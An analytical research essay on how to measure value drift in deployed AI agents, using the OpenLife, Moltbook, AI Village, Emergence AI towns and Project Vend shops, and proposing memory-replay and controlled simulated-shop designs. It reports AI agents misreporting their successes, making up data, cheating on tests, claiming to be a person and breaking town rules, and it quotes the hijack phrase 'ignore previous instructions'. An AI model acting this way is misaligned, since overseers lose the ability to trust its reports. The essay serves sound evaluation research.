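Several of these problems came up in a single project, *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), which ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, until mid-June. The agents had no assigned task beyond keeping themselves going on a limited budget. They talked on Discord, a chat service, and used their own persistent memory. The researchers, who study artificial life, describe the project as a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment.

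The agents' finances were a poor guide to their priorities. They started with a balance of $600 and would shut down once they had spent it. None earned enough to continue, so on May 9 the researchers introduced an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by an agent called sami, the first income any of the six earned on its own. If an agent's balance held up better after May 9, the most likely reason would be the allowance rather than a change in how carefully the agent spent.

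The rules for OpenLife's agents changed halfway through, so a count of forbidden acts would not have measured the same thing before and after. OpenLife uses OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform whose default prompt included an instruction not to pursue "self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking." The researchers deleted this instruction in late April. Trying to earn money was therefore arguably against the rules in early April but not in June.

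The agents' self-descriptions also changed with their circumstances. At first the scaffold woke sami every five minutes, even overnight, which used up most of its daily budget. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent chose its name and rewrote its identity file around a greeting to "the next self who wakes up." Masumori and colleagues take this as evidence that a threat to an agent's survival can change how it describes itself, but not as proof of a stable identity. They didn't test whether sami's choices changed too.

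The researchers also measured how often agents acted on their own initiative. They classed a Discord message as spontaneous if nobody else had posted in the previous 15 minutes, so the result depends on how busy the chat is. Suppose an agent posts at random times and ignores everyone else. If the others post a total of eight messages an hour at random, 14% of its messages will follow 15 minutes of silence. If they post two an hour, 61% will. This effect can't explain the steep rise in spontaneous messages after late April, because their number grew as well as their share. But it may have helped keep the share high after May 9, when the chat became quieter.

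### What the separability score measures

To find out whether the agents were becoming distinct individuals, Masumori and colleagues took the text that each produced without an incoming message. A language model turned each piece into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content ended up close together. The researchers then calculated how tightly each agent's texts clustered, using a silhouette score. For one text, it is

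score = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

Here a is the text's average distance from the same agent's other texts, and b is its average distance from the texts of the nearest other agent. The average score over all texts is near 0 when the agents' texts are mixed together and approaches 1 when each agent's texts form a tight, separate cluster.

The score was near zero in early April, peaked in mid-May, and then settled well above its starting level. But it stayed near zero in Discord conversations.

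New projects alone could produce such a rise. The agent uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music, while the agent liv made animations from text characters. Suppose both had first written mainly about their budgets, with a = 0.60 and b = 0.63, for a score of 0.05. Once uro writes about chords and liv about animation, a might fall to 0.50 and b rise to 0.70, which would raise the score to 0.29 even if both agents were as honest and thrifty as before.

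Masumori and colleagues likewise write that the score reflects each agent's "concerns and behavior, not a stable personality." The Discord result supports this, because the same agents were hard to tell apart in a shared conversation. The score therefore probably depends heavily on what the agents are writing about.

The late-April changes are another possible cause. Until then, the prompt presented every agent as a personal assistant. The researchers replaced this with "artificial life, living in the real world" and relabeled the assistant and user in the agents' transcripts as "Self" and "Other." Agents that all play an assistant may sound alike, so removing the role could have exposed differences that were there from the start. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the new framing from behavior that emerged by itself. They also added tools and other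 components throughout the run, often at the agents' request.

The six agents ran on four models, which could account for some of those differences. But sami and uro both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and liv and ne both ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so scoring each pair separately would remove differences between models from the comparison. Running copies of the June agents with the early-April prompt would show how much of their distinctness depended on the new prompt.

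### A social network of unknown agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has far more agents than OpenLife, but outsiders know much less about them. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) contains 2.6 million posts by 175,886 agents, collected over 78 days. It records each agent's name, profile and posts, and has a field for the owner's X handle, but none for the agent's prompt, model or memory.

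An owner can change an agent's behavior substantially by editing one file. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, put thirteen agents with known settings on Moltbook for a week. Changing only the personality file raised the average message length from 9 words to 261 and the rate of contradiction from 3% to 33%. They measured contradiction by counting phrases such as "I disagree" and "but." With the default personality, an agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 92 words per message and one on Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 216. They ran only one agent per condition, so the exact differences are uncertain. In the archive, if an owner edited the file or switched models, it would look like a change in the agent itself.

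The same problem affects counts of harmful posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that set the agents' beliefs and posting rules, so a manipulative post may show only what the owner wanted. Keyword matching also causes errors. Gautam and colleagues flag a post as an attempt to hijack other agents if it contains phrases such as "ignore previous instructions." A post that quotes such a phrase to warn other agents would be flagged too, so the count could rise as agents became more careful.

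It isn't always clear whether an agent chose to write a post. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked for human influence in the timing of posts, since OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule. Of the accounts with at least five posts, 15% posted at regular intervals, which Li treats as a sign of autonomy, and 55% posted irregularly, which Li treats as a sign of human prompting. *Autoreflection* (2026) objects that an agent can also post irregularly because someone mentioned it or because its owner's laptop shut down.

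Li tested the method on a 44-hour shutdown of the platform but explains the result in two incompatible ways. Li writes in one passage that scheduled agents return late because their owners have to log them in again, and in another that they return early because they don't need this help.

The shutdown also reduced the share of content using the phrase "my human" from 17.2% to 4.4%. Li traced the phrase to Moltbook's instruction file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day. Li attributes the fall to a temporary disruption of these suggestions. An observer unaware of the instruction file could easily mistake the fall for value drift and conclude that agents had become less attached to their owners.

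Population averages are also hard to compare over time because the population keeps changing. About 2,267 new agents appeared in the archive each day, and 28.5% of all agents posted only once. Li found that of 629 agents with regular schedules in an early period, 474 posted nothing in the later one. An average for April therefore describes largely different agents from an average for February, so any difference between them is partly due to the change in agents.

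A few accounts can also dominate an average over posts. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account that posted 6,384 times in 15 days, while the archive's median was four posts. The study did not verify that the accounts it covered were non-human.

These problems combine in Gautam and colleagues' sentiment score. Its daily average swung between −0.04 and +0.46 in the first two weeks and stayed between 0.13 and 0.21 from late February. This doesn't establish that the agents' mood settled, because the mix of agents and topics could have settled without any agent's outlook changing. The score also comes from tools built for human writing, and 64% of the posts concern cryptocurrency, where the tools can misscore words such as "moon" and "explode".

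### The Agent Stability Index

Rath combines many measures into a single Agent Stability Index, intended to detect drift in teams of agents. It has twelve components in four groups, each scaled so that 1 means perfect stability:

index = 0.30 × response consistency + 0.25 × tool use + 0.25 × coordination + 0.20 × behavioral boundaries

Each group's score is the average of three components. The tool use group covers which tools the agents call, in what order, and with what settings. The behavioral boundaries group covers output length, new kinds of errors, and how often people have to step in. The index signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

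A new task could trigger this signal. One component compares answers to equivalent requests, so a new task should affect it little, but most of the others don't control for the task. Suppose a team switches from writing reports to repairing databases, and its tool use score falls to 0.4 while its scores in the other three groups fall to 0.8. The index is then 0.70, which counts as drift even if the team is doing what its owner asked.

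The index could also miss a real change. Suppose a shop agent starts overpaying its suppliers but uses the same tools in the same order and writes the same kinds of messages. If the component for tool settings falls from 1 to 0 and nothing else changes, the index is still 0.92.

The paper's most striking figure is a 42% fall in task success, from 87.3% to 50.6%. It comes from 847 simulated workflows, which Rath modeled on the characteristics of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Rath compared systems with a low index to systems with a high one, instead of following the same systems over time. Readers could easily miss that the data are simulated, because Rath writes in the limitations section that they derive from "enterprise applications in financial services" and refers to observation windows of up to 18 months.

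Some of the other results are partly circular. Drifting systems needed 0.98 human interventions per task, compared with 0.31 for stable ones, but the intervention rate is part of the index. Rath's most effective single remedy was adding examples of the agents' early behavior to their prompts, which reduced drift by 70% in the simulation. Such examples would make later behavior resemble early behavior, and so raise the index, whether or not the agents' decisions improved.

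To validate the index, researchers would have to test it on real agents in cases where they know the answer. The index should stay high when an agent with an unchanged memory gets a new task, and fall when researchers plant a memory known to worsen the agent's choices. It should also predict a separate measure, such as success on a fixed set of tasks.

### The analyst's choices when a model reads the transcripts

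Many acts make sense only in context, so researchers increasingly ask another model to label transcripts. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes software for this from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The analyst defines the categories, a judge model labels the agent's activities, and the software links each label to the transcript. The paper warns that the analyst still chooses the judge model, the wording of the categories, the unit to label and the statistics, and that a series of reasonable choices can lead to a finding nobody can reproduce.

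With three judge models, four sets of instructions, three units (a message, an episode or a day) and two definitions of deception, an analyst can run 72 different analyses. If each has a 5% chance of showing drift where there is none, between three and four will falsely show drift on average.

*From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities* (Abolhasani, Firoozfar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the labeling method can matter. The researchers labeled the same 4,434 Moltbook threads in three ways, two of which used the same model.

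| Method | Threads with a request for a reply | Threads where commenters identify with the original poster |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 76.4% | 7.2% |
| Model without grouped posts | 12.7% | 27.4% |
| Same model with similar posts grouped together | 15.6% | 39.2% |

An analyst who switched from the second method to the third partway through a study would find agents identifying with each other more often, even if the agents' behavior had not changed. An expert checked 200 posts for any of the study's three social cues and agreed with the grouped labels on 86.5% of the posts, the ungrouped labels on 70% and the keywords on 64.5%.

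The problem also occurs outside Moltbook. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labeling tasks from published social science with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Even the most capable models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. A researcher who chose among the models and a few prompt wordings could have produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed. Newer models may make fewer errors, but analysts can choose among them just as freely.

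Fixing the categories in advance removes some of that freedom. Pilditch and colleagues advise analysts to develop categories on one set of transcripts and assess them on another. Their software adds a "none of the above" option to its built-in labels, so the judge doesn't have to force new behavior into an old category. If the judge chooses that option more often in later months, the categories may no longer fit what the agent does.

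The judge must also stay the same. A provider can change a model without changing its name, so labeling the transcripts from all dates together is safer than labeling them month by month. If that isn't possible, the analyst can relabel some of the earliest transcripts at the end and look for differences. Transect can reuse stored answers when it repeats a request, so the analyst would have to start the relabeling with an empty store. Otherwise, a changed judge could appear perfectly consistent.

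A judge that knows a transcript comes from the tenth week of a drift study may be quicker to see drift in it. To prevent this, analysts can remove dates and version names and shuffle the passages, even when working from existing logs. Transect's built-in activity labels are less suitable for judging shuffled passages, because the judge works through a run in order and sees the label it gave the preceding stretch. Analysts can instead write their own version that judges each passage separately.

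None of these steps shows that the labels are correct. In Pilditch and colleagues' example, Claude Opus 4.7 labeled each of 580 outputs from a research agent five times, and all five labels matched for 81.7% of the outputs. But a model can repeat the same mistake five times, and the agent being judged also ran on Claude Opus 4.7. Only two outputs received the label for forming hypotheses. The agent may have formed few, or the judge may have missed some because it had to choose one main activity per output.

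People need to check a sample of labels from every period, because the judge's accuracy can change along with the agent's writing. Suppose an agent makes false claims in 10% of its reports all year. The judge flags 90% of those reports in spring, when the agent writes plainly, but only 60% in fall, when its prose is more elaborate. The measured rate falls from 9% to 6%, although the agent is no more honest.

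Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers combined human and model labels without correction. But a sample that small can detect only large changes, because its estimate of a 20% rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

### What a stable measure requires

A stable measure has to separate the agent's choices from its mix of tasks. Suppose an agent makes false claims in 20% of its fundraising emails and 2% of its coding reports. In March its work is split evenly between the two, and in June only a tenth of it is fundraising. Its overall rate falls from 11% to 3.8%, even though its rate for each task hasn't changed. Weighting June's rates by March's mix of tasks gives 11% again.

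This adjustment works only if both kinds of task occur in both months and each kind stays about as tempting from one month to the next. When an agent moves from a fundraiser to a chess tournament, the two months may have no kind of task in common. A fixed probe avoids this problem because the agent gets the same test each time.

The measure should record a choice that someone can check, such as a price paid or a refund refused. Statements can still be useful if researchers can compare them with a record, as Akkil and colleagues did when they checked claims of poverty against the towns' ledger. As with the towns' crimes, researchers should compare rates, such as the share of refund requests refused, instead of totals.

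Researchers also need to know how much the measure varies when nothing has changed. They can find out by giving the same probes to copies of an agent with the same memory on several days. If the share of discounts granted varies between 20% and 30% across those days, a rise from 22% to 28% over three months is no evidence of drift.

A change also has to appear in more than one kind of choice to count as value drift, so researchers need probes on late fees and supplier contracts as well as discounts. They should report the results separately, because a combined score could make a large change in discounts look like a moderate change in all three.

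## What existing logs could still reveal

Researchers can also probe past versions of an agent if someone saved its memory. No operators are known to have probed their agents while they ran, but the records they kept could partly make up for this.

| Deployment | What outsiders can get | Best answer those records could give |
|---|---|---|
| AI Village | Memories, model messages, chat, actions and screenshots, on request | Whether the memory that one agent built up changed its choices in several kinds of situation |
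| Emergence World | Prompts, and promised logs of one run per town | Whether agents in that run broke rules only after others had done so near them |
| Project Vend and Andon Labs' shops | Excerpts, graphs and totals | None on value drift until the companies release more |
| Moltbook | Public posts and profiles | Whether an account's posts changed, but not why |

### What the AI Village release contains

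In June 2026 the Village's organizers announced that researchers could get its data through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* covers 31 agents and lists about 165,000 memory entries, 123,000 chat messages and 1.14 million steps of computer use. Each step includes the agent's action, the model's messages, the tool's output and a reference to a screenshot. Everything has a timestamp, and the organizers add data about once a week.

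Applicants have to describe what they plan to do, and staff review each request by hand. The terms forbid identifying individuals. They also forbid training or fine-tuning a model on the data without written permission. The test described below should be allowed, because putting an old memory into a prompt doesn't change the model's weights.

The logs mainly lack the exact text that each model received. The Village's system prompts and code are not public, and AI Digest left out the raw record of requests to the models, though it may share it with vetted researchers. A file of dated changes to the prompts, tools, memory system and roster partly makes up for this. The model's messages are also uncertain evidence of its reasoning, since a separate model may have written the summaries of Gemini's thoughts.

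An agent's memory on a given date consists of its most recent rewrite plus any notes added since, so a researcher who loaded every entry up to that date would restore facts the agent had already forgotten. Binksmith describes one entry for every 40 logged actions, but the table has about five, so a row may hold only part of a note. A few of the withheld prompts would be enough to check the reconstruction.

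### What researchers have published so far

By early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that loads the Village's old memories into a model. Most published findings compare models with one another. In its August post, for example, AI Village wrote that Gemini agents casually make up data and that GPT agents have cheated from the start, citing o3 on a personality test and GPT-5.5 at Wordle. The dataset's sample script counts uses of "genuinely," which Claude agents write 2.3 times as often as all the other agents combined.

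AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* lists a few newer projects, including a post on persuasion by DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and the guest post on Gemini's "compounding misalignment." It also lists the winners of a Swarmchasing Hackathon, but that event was probably about other agents. Its headline finding was "the first known Chinese fleet of agents," and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes the Swarmchasers as a group that looks for traces of unknown agents on public websites.

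Larger studies of agent logs may exclude the Village because of how they select data. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), for example, kept 27,803 of 345,667 records of agents working on 21 benchmarks, and discarded every run with more than one agent.

Two programs could support a first attempt. AI Digest offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for exploring the data. MATS, a research mentoring program, says on its *AI Village* project page that participants with an approved project can use the Village's own setup and computing budget, which would give them the real scaffold instead of a reconstruction.

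### Memory replay

Memory replay applies the same-day comparison to an agent's snapshots from several dates, with two more sets of copies as controls. One set has an empty memory. The other has a different agent's memory of the same length, which shows how much any long record of Village life affects the answers.

The Village suits this method because its agents regularly start new sessions from their memories. A copy started from a saved memory is therefore in nearly the same position as the original agent was in at the time.

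Gemini 2.5 Pro is the obvious first subject because it was still active in November 2026, so the model was still available, and because it has a long history of blaming its computer for its own mistakes. The researcher should choose snapshots by calendar date, such as the last working day of every second month, because picking the day when Gemini seemed at its worst would almost guarantee a peak in the results.

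In one possible probe, a copy is playing an assigned game when a button fails to respond. The prompt then shows that the button works when clicked in the center, and the copy decides whether to keep playing or document the fault. The percentages below are invented and show the share of 200 trials in which copies would abandon the game under three possible outcomes.

| Memory loaded | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
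|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 8% | 30% | 8% |
| Another agent's, same length | 10% | 31% | 27% |
| Gemini's, August 2025 | 14% | 29% | 26% |
| Gemini's, February 2026 | 25% | 32% | 28% |
| Gemini's, mid-June 2026 | 41% | 30% | 27% |

Outcome A would support drift. In this outcome, copies with later memories abandon the game more often, and the other agent's memory has almost no effect. The abandonment rates with that memory and with Gemini's June memory differ by 31 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

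Outcome B would count against drift. Copies with no history would abandon the game as often as copies with 14 months of history, so the model would have had this tendency from the start. With 200 trials per memory, the experiment could still miss a real difference of up to about 9 points.

Outcome C would also count against it. In that outcome, any long memory makes the copies less likely to finish the game, perhaps by distracting them, and what happened to Gemini in particular makes no difference.

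Even outcome A would concern only one kind of choice, so the researcher would need similar probes that don't involve buttons. For example, a colleague's spreadsheet could contain a mistake, and the copy could either correct it or open an investigation. If the June copies investigate there too, their change is broader than a habit about buttons.

The researcher could then look for the cause by deleting every passage about bugs and adversaries from the June memory. If the rate falls back to about 10%, those passages caused the increase, and adding them to an empty memory should raise the rate again.

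The intervention of June 22, 2026 provides two snapshots to compare, one from the last working day before it and one from that evening. In a replay, unlike on the day itself, Gemini's goal and company would be the same before and after the correction. The researcher would run the button probe with and without the proof that the button works. If the earlier copies abandon the game only when they lack the proof, a false belief explains their behavior. If they abandon it even with the proof, they either distrust the proof or care about something other than the game.

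Running each of the four probes 200 times on each of the five memories would take 4,000 short tests. Even if each test took several steps, the experiment would need only a few percent as many actions as AI Digest had counted for Gemini in the Village by November.

### What replay can miss

An agent's answers to a probe may not match how it acts during its work. It may recognize the probe as a test, or it may behave well when asked one clear question but badly after an hour of failed clicks.

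A researcher can check whether replayed copies behave like the original agent by comparing them with real decisions in the logs. Suppose Gemini abandoned its assigned task at 12 of 40 recorded moments in June when something on its screen had gone wrong. The researcher would rebuild each moment from the chat, recent actions and screenshot, and load the June memory. If the copies abandon the task at about 30% of those moments, the replay reproduces the agent's behavior reasonably well, but if they do so at only 5%, the probe results are weak evidence about the real agent. If the check succeeds, the researcher can also use the same 40 moments as probes, replaying them with the February memory to see what changes.

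A replay needs the same model that produced the log, so retired models are a harder limit. Binksmith notes that agents sometimes leave the Village because a company has shut down their model. Their memories remain in the dataset, but loading them into a newer model would only show how the newer model responds to the text. Akkil and colleagues plan to name the closest successor to any retired model in their study, which would help someone run a similar town but not replay the original one.

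Replay also removes live interaction with the other agents. A copy can read what DeepSeek wrote to Gemini, but DeepSeek can't respond to what the copy says next. If Gemini's suspicions grew mainly because others kept agreeing with it, a single copy would show less change than the original agent did. Replaying a small group together would restore some of that interaction, but each conversation would develop differently, so the researcher would need many more runs.

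Finally, the memory file leaves out notes that agents keep elsewhere. GitHub normally stores earlier versions of every file, so a researcher with access could recover the notes kept there as they were on the relevant date. Emails and shared documents would be harder to recover.

### Comparing an agent with itself around dated changes

Unlike replay, which shows what effects a memory can have, the logs show what the agent actually did. The simplest way to use them is to compare one agent's behavior before and after a dated change in its surroundings. Because the agent is the same throughout, a difference in behavior can't come from a change in which agents are being compared.

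The outcome has to be measurable both before and after the change. One candidate is the share of an agent's claims of success that its screenshots contradict. AI Digest warns that agents misreport what happened and advises researchers to check the screenshots.

Many dates are unusable because several things changed at once. On August 18, 2025, for example, three new agents joined and a contest to complete online games began, according to AI Digest's timeline. If o3 behaved differently that week, the cause could be the contest or the new agents.

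A change partway through a goal is more useful. The organizers may have closed the chat to viewers during the summer 2025 merchandise contest, but they have given conflicting dates. The dataset includes messages from human viewers, so the date of the last one should show when the chat closed. If it closed during the contest, the same agents worked on the same task with and without an audience.

Some changes affected only certain agents. Gemini agents received an instruction never to make more than one tool call in a response, for example. The other agents working in the same weeks can serve as a comparison:

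effect = (Gemini after − Gemini before) − (others after − others before)

If false claims of success fall from 20% to 12% for a Gemini agent and from 10% to 9% for the others, the estimated effect is a fall of 7 percentage points.

When a change made on a Monday affected every agent, researchers can compare that day with other Mondays, since the agents usually got a new goal on Mondays anyway. Suppose a researcher measures how much an agent's rate of false claims jumps on 40 Mondays when only the goal changed, and on one when the staff also edited the prompt. If the edit made no difference, the chance that its Monday would have one of the two largest jumps is 2/41, or 0.049. A jump that ranks lower is hard to distinguish from the usual effect of a new goal.

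For studying value drift, the periods between changes to an agent's setup matter more than sudden shifts in its behavior. A sudden shift on the date of a prompt edit suggests that the edit caused it. A gradual increase in a behavior over several weeks, with the same prompt and similar tasks, would be consistent with a change building up in the agent's memory and would be a good reason to replay the memories from those weeks.

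The agents often rewrite their memories, and these rewrites are also dated changes. If an agent makes more false claims as its memory fills and fewer just after shortening it, something in the deleted text is a plausible cause. The most extreme case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which removed 95% of its memory file in May 2026, although any notes it kept on GitHub could still have influenced it.

### Outcomes that values should not affect

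A provider can change a model without announcing it, and the staff may have forgotten to record a change to the scaffold. To catch these changes, the researcher should also track outcomes that have little to do with values, such as how often an agent misses a button it tries to click. All the agents have Gmail accounts, so many of them have clicked the same Send button for months. DeepSeek-V3.2 can't see screenshots and works by typing commands, so the researcher could track its rate of malformed commands instead.

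Suppose that in one week an agent's false claims of success rise from 10% to 16% and its misclicks on the Send button rise from 5% to 8%. Both have gone up by 60%, so a general change in the model or scaffold is a better explanation than a loss of honesty. If the misclicks had stayed at 5%, a general change would be less likely, though the provider could still have altered something that affects only what the agent claims.

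Misclicks aren't completely independent of values either. An agent that cares less about doing its work properly might click less carefully, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's theory about a hostile computer began with misclicks. Using several such outcomes reduces the risk of relying on a bad one.

Skill questions are also useful in memory replay, where they can help show whether a long, muddled memory has made a copy worse at everything. If copies with the June memory also fail simple arithmetic more often, their poor choices may reflect confusion rather than value drift. An unannounced update can't explain differences between the copies, because they all run on the same model on the same day.

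### Who broke the rules first in Emergence AI's towns

Researchers could use Emergence AI's logs to test its claim that agents take on their neighbors' norms. Akkil and colleagues write that their platform records every action, conversation, memory and vote, and they promise to release logs and tool-call traces for the published run of each town. Those records should show when each agent first suffered or stood near a violation, and when it first committed one.

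An agent that broke a rule before encountering another agent's violation can't have learned to do so from its neighbors. Breaking a rule after encountering a violation is weaker evidence that the agent did learn from them, because in a town where buildings burn from the first days, nearly every later offense follows someone else's. The researcher would therefore compare rule-breaking on the same dates between agents that had already encountered a violation and agents that had not.

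In the paper's breakdown of the mixed town, the eight agents other than Flora and Mira committed only 21 violations. That is hardly enough to prove that violations spread between agents, but it could be strong evidence against spreading if most of the violations happened before the agent responsible had encountered a violation by another agent.

The company makes the opposite claim about the Grok agents, that their law-abiding neighbors restrained them. The mixed town's first day is the most informative, because the Grok town turned violent so quickly. If the Grok agents in the mixed town were peaceful from the first hour, their neighbors or roles changed their situation immediately, and their values need not have drifted. A high rate of violence that fell over several days would fit the company's account better.

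Memory replay would also work for Kade, as long as Anthropic still offers Claude Sonnet 4.6. Lovely, another Claude agent, lived in the same town with the same arsonist, so its memory can serve as a control. The probe would give a copy of the model one agent's memory and a scenario in which a neighbor has just burned down its home. The copy could then steal from that neighbor, file a complaint at the police station or propose a law. In a second version, it could steal from someone harmless. If Kade's memory makes theft more likely than Lovely's does only in the first version, Kade had learned to retaliate against an arsonist. If it also makes theft from the harmless person more likely, that would look more like Kade had adopted the town's norms.

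### What the shops would have to release

Outsiders can't run any of these tests on the shops because Anthropic and Andon Labs have published stories, quotations and totals instead of full records. The most important missing records are dated copies of the agent's notes. For Project Vend, if the notes from just before and just after Claudius claimed to be a person were available, the replay could show whether the episode left it less trusting. Anthropic developed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it should be able to run this test even if it no longer sells access to the model.

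The companies would also have to release every request for a discount, including those the agent refused. Published counts of discounts leave out the refusals, so nobody can calculate how often the agent gave in to a given kind of customer. With complete chats in which a consistent code replaced each name, a researcher could compare how the agent responded to polite first-time requests in the first and last months. A dated list of prompts, models, tools and staff interventions would show which months are comparable.

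Andon Labs already has each vending-machine agent's daily answers to a question about its goals. Publishing them in date order, alongside each day's prices and refunds, would show whether an agent's stated goals changed before its prices did.

Privacy is a bigger obstacle at Andon Market, where the records concern a few identifiable employees. Andon Labs could publish its probes in advance, run them itself on Luna's saved memories, and release only the results. Even without probes, it would help to know the day the employee handbook disappeared from Luna's working memory. If Luna was already excusing late arrivals while it could still read its own rules, forgetting them can't explain its early leniency.

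## A deployment design that could detect value drift

Even complete records from Andon Market would cover only one manager in one shop. To find out whether weeks of trading change an agent's values, researchers would have to run the same shop many times and control what each agent remembers. A simulated shop suits this better than a village because each run needs only one agent, which keeps the same goal throughout.

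Most of the necessary methods already exist. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated social network of 50 agents ten times from the same starting state, for a total of 700 hours. They saved every agent's full state at eleven points in each run and tested copies to avoid disturbing the running agents. They also gave twenty agents the memory of a strongly authoritarian agent. On average, the recipients' results on a set of personality tests moved about 60% of the way toward that agent's. The study used only one donor, so other memories may have weaker effects. The agents had no job to do, and the study did not compare growing memories with frozen ones.

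### Starting the same shop many times

The simulated shop sells snacks to students. Its agent sets prices, orders stock, and answers requests for discounts and late payment. Another language model plays the customers. Unlike the customers in Vending-Bench, these can haggle, remember promises, and tell each other what worked.

Every run starts from one saved state, with the same stock, balance and customers. The agent also starts with a short memory containing the owner's rules and the suppliers' contact details. A rival shop opens in week three of every run, so the researchers know when the agent's situation changes.

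The model and scaffold stay fixed. Alisch and colleagues ran an open-weight model on their own hardware to avoid unannounced updates. Researchers who need a hosted model should run all the groups at the same time, so that any update affects every group.

To hold a scaffold constant, researchers have to write down more than most studies do. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, reviewed 28 published simulations and found that none fully specified its main request to the model. They also rebuilt a game in which agents settle on a shared name for something. When one instruction was left out, which told the model to answer as an outside observer instead of as a player, the share of runs that settled on one of the two names rose from 35% to 100%. Their checklist covers the exact model version, the rule for shortening memory, what the software does with a reply it can't read, and the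 number of runs.

The design should also specify how much the agent does in the eight weeks. At the pace of Vending-Bench 2, eight weeks would take fewer than 1,000 messages, too few for memory to build up much. An agent that works 20 hours a week, as the AI Village's agents did for a time, would work 160 hours. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's average of roughly 180 actions an hour, it would take about 29,000 actions and, with one memory update every 40 actions, update its memory about 720 times. Because the students are simulated, the agent could do all this in one week by running around the clock.

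### Three kinds of memory

The researchers divide the runs into three groups that differ only in what happens to the agent's memory. In the growing group, agents add to their notes and rewrite them as usual. In the frozen group, agents can take notes during a session, but the scaffold discards them when the session ends and reloads the starting memory. In the reset group, memory grows for four weeks, returns to its starting state, and grows for another four.

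A frozen agent would soon reorder goods it had already bought, as Mona did in Stockholm. All three groups therefore need a ledger of stock, orders and bills that the scaffold keeps outside the agent's memory. The ledger should leave out past discounts, or a frozen agent could learn from it what precedents it had set.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar comparison between agents with accumulated memory and reset agents, and notes that what counts as a reset depends on where the memory is stored. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) rewrote an agent's description of itself to favor quick, decisive answers, then let the agent build up memories. Restoring the original description but keeping the memories undid only about a third of the resulting shift in the agent's behavior. The experiment used only five tasks, graded by another model, but it is a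 good reason to reset the agent's notes, self-description, saved files and chat history together.

A probe given right after a complete reset adds no evidence, as Tallam also points out. Once the prompt and memory are back at their starting state, the model receives the same input as an agent that never changed, so the probe's result must match the frozen group's, apart from chance.

The useful evidence comes from how the reset agents behave in the shop. Each has its starting memory again, but its customers have had four weeks to learn how to bargain with it. If most of the agents have developed the same habits again by week eight, the shop produces those habits reliably. If they develop different ones, chance events probably played a larger part.

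Researchers could create the shop's reset group by copying each growing run at the end of week four and resetting the memory in the copy, so they wouldn't have to run the first half separately for that group. *SocioVerse2* (2026) describes a simulator that can branch from an earlier run at a chosen step, restore each agent's memory and compute only the steps that follow.

### Weekly snapshots and probes on copies

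Each week, the software saves everything it would need to restart the agent, including the clock and the position of the random number generator. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found that omitting the generator's position can make restored copies misleading. They restored snapshots of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then let a fixed program continue from each one. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states tested, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Saving the generator's position removed every difference.

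These differences never changed the final result of the task, and no language model was involved, so it is unclear how much they matter for real agents. Hosted models often can't be replayed exactly, so researchers can check whether restored copies make each choice about as often, on average, as the running agent does.

The probes go only to copies of the agent. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) used a similar safeguard when it tested agents after each of ten memory updates. The agents could read their memory during a test but not change it, and the test logs never entered later memory.

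In the shop, the probes cover discounts, late payments and supplier contracts. Each comes in two versions, one with the owner's rules and the relevant costs restated and one without them. Arithmetic questions check whether the copy can still calculate a margin. Some copies also receive a neutral memory of the same length, as in the experiment by Dabas and colleagues.

### Deciding in advance what would count as drift

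Suppose agents grant 20% of discount requests at the start, and the researchers care only about changes of at least 10 percentage points. Before the first run, they publish the pattern of results that would support each conclusion. The last column refers to copies of agents from the growing group.

| Conclusion | Growing memory | Frozen memory | Reset after week four | Copies told the rules and costs |
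|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value drift | Running agents and copies grant more discounts, and copies also change on late payments or supplier contracts | No change | Running agents grant fewer discounts right after the reset | Still grant more than frozen copies |
| Situation effect | Running agents grant more, but copies don't | Running agents grant more, but copies don't | The reset makes no difference | Same as frozen copies |
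| Forgetting | Running agents and copies grant more | No change | Running agents grant fewer right after the reset | Same as frozen copies |
| No detectable change | Within 10 points of the frozen group | No change | The reset makes no difference | Within 10 points of frozen copies |

Two of these can happen at once. If the rival's arrival raises discounts by 10 points in every group, but discounts in the growing group rise by 25 points in total, the other 15 points still need an explanation. A false belief would produce the same pattern as forgetting, so the researchers would have to read the agents' notes to tell them apart.

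The frozen copies also need the restated rules, because models sometimes ignore information they have. In the pilot for *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents failed to act on a correct fact in their context about half the time. Ignoring a restated rule counts as drift only if agents with accumulated memories do it more often than the frozen copies.

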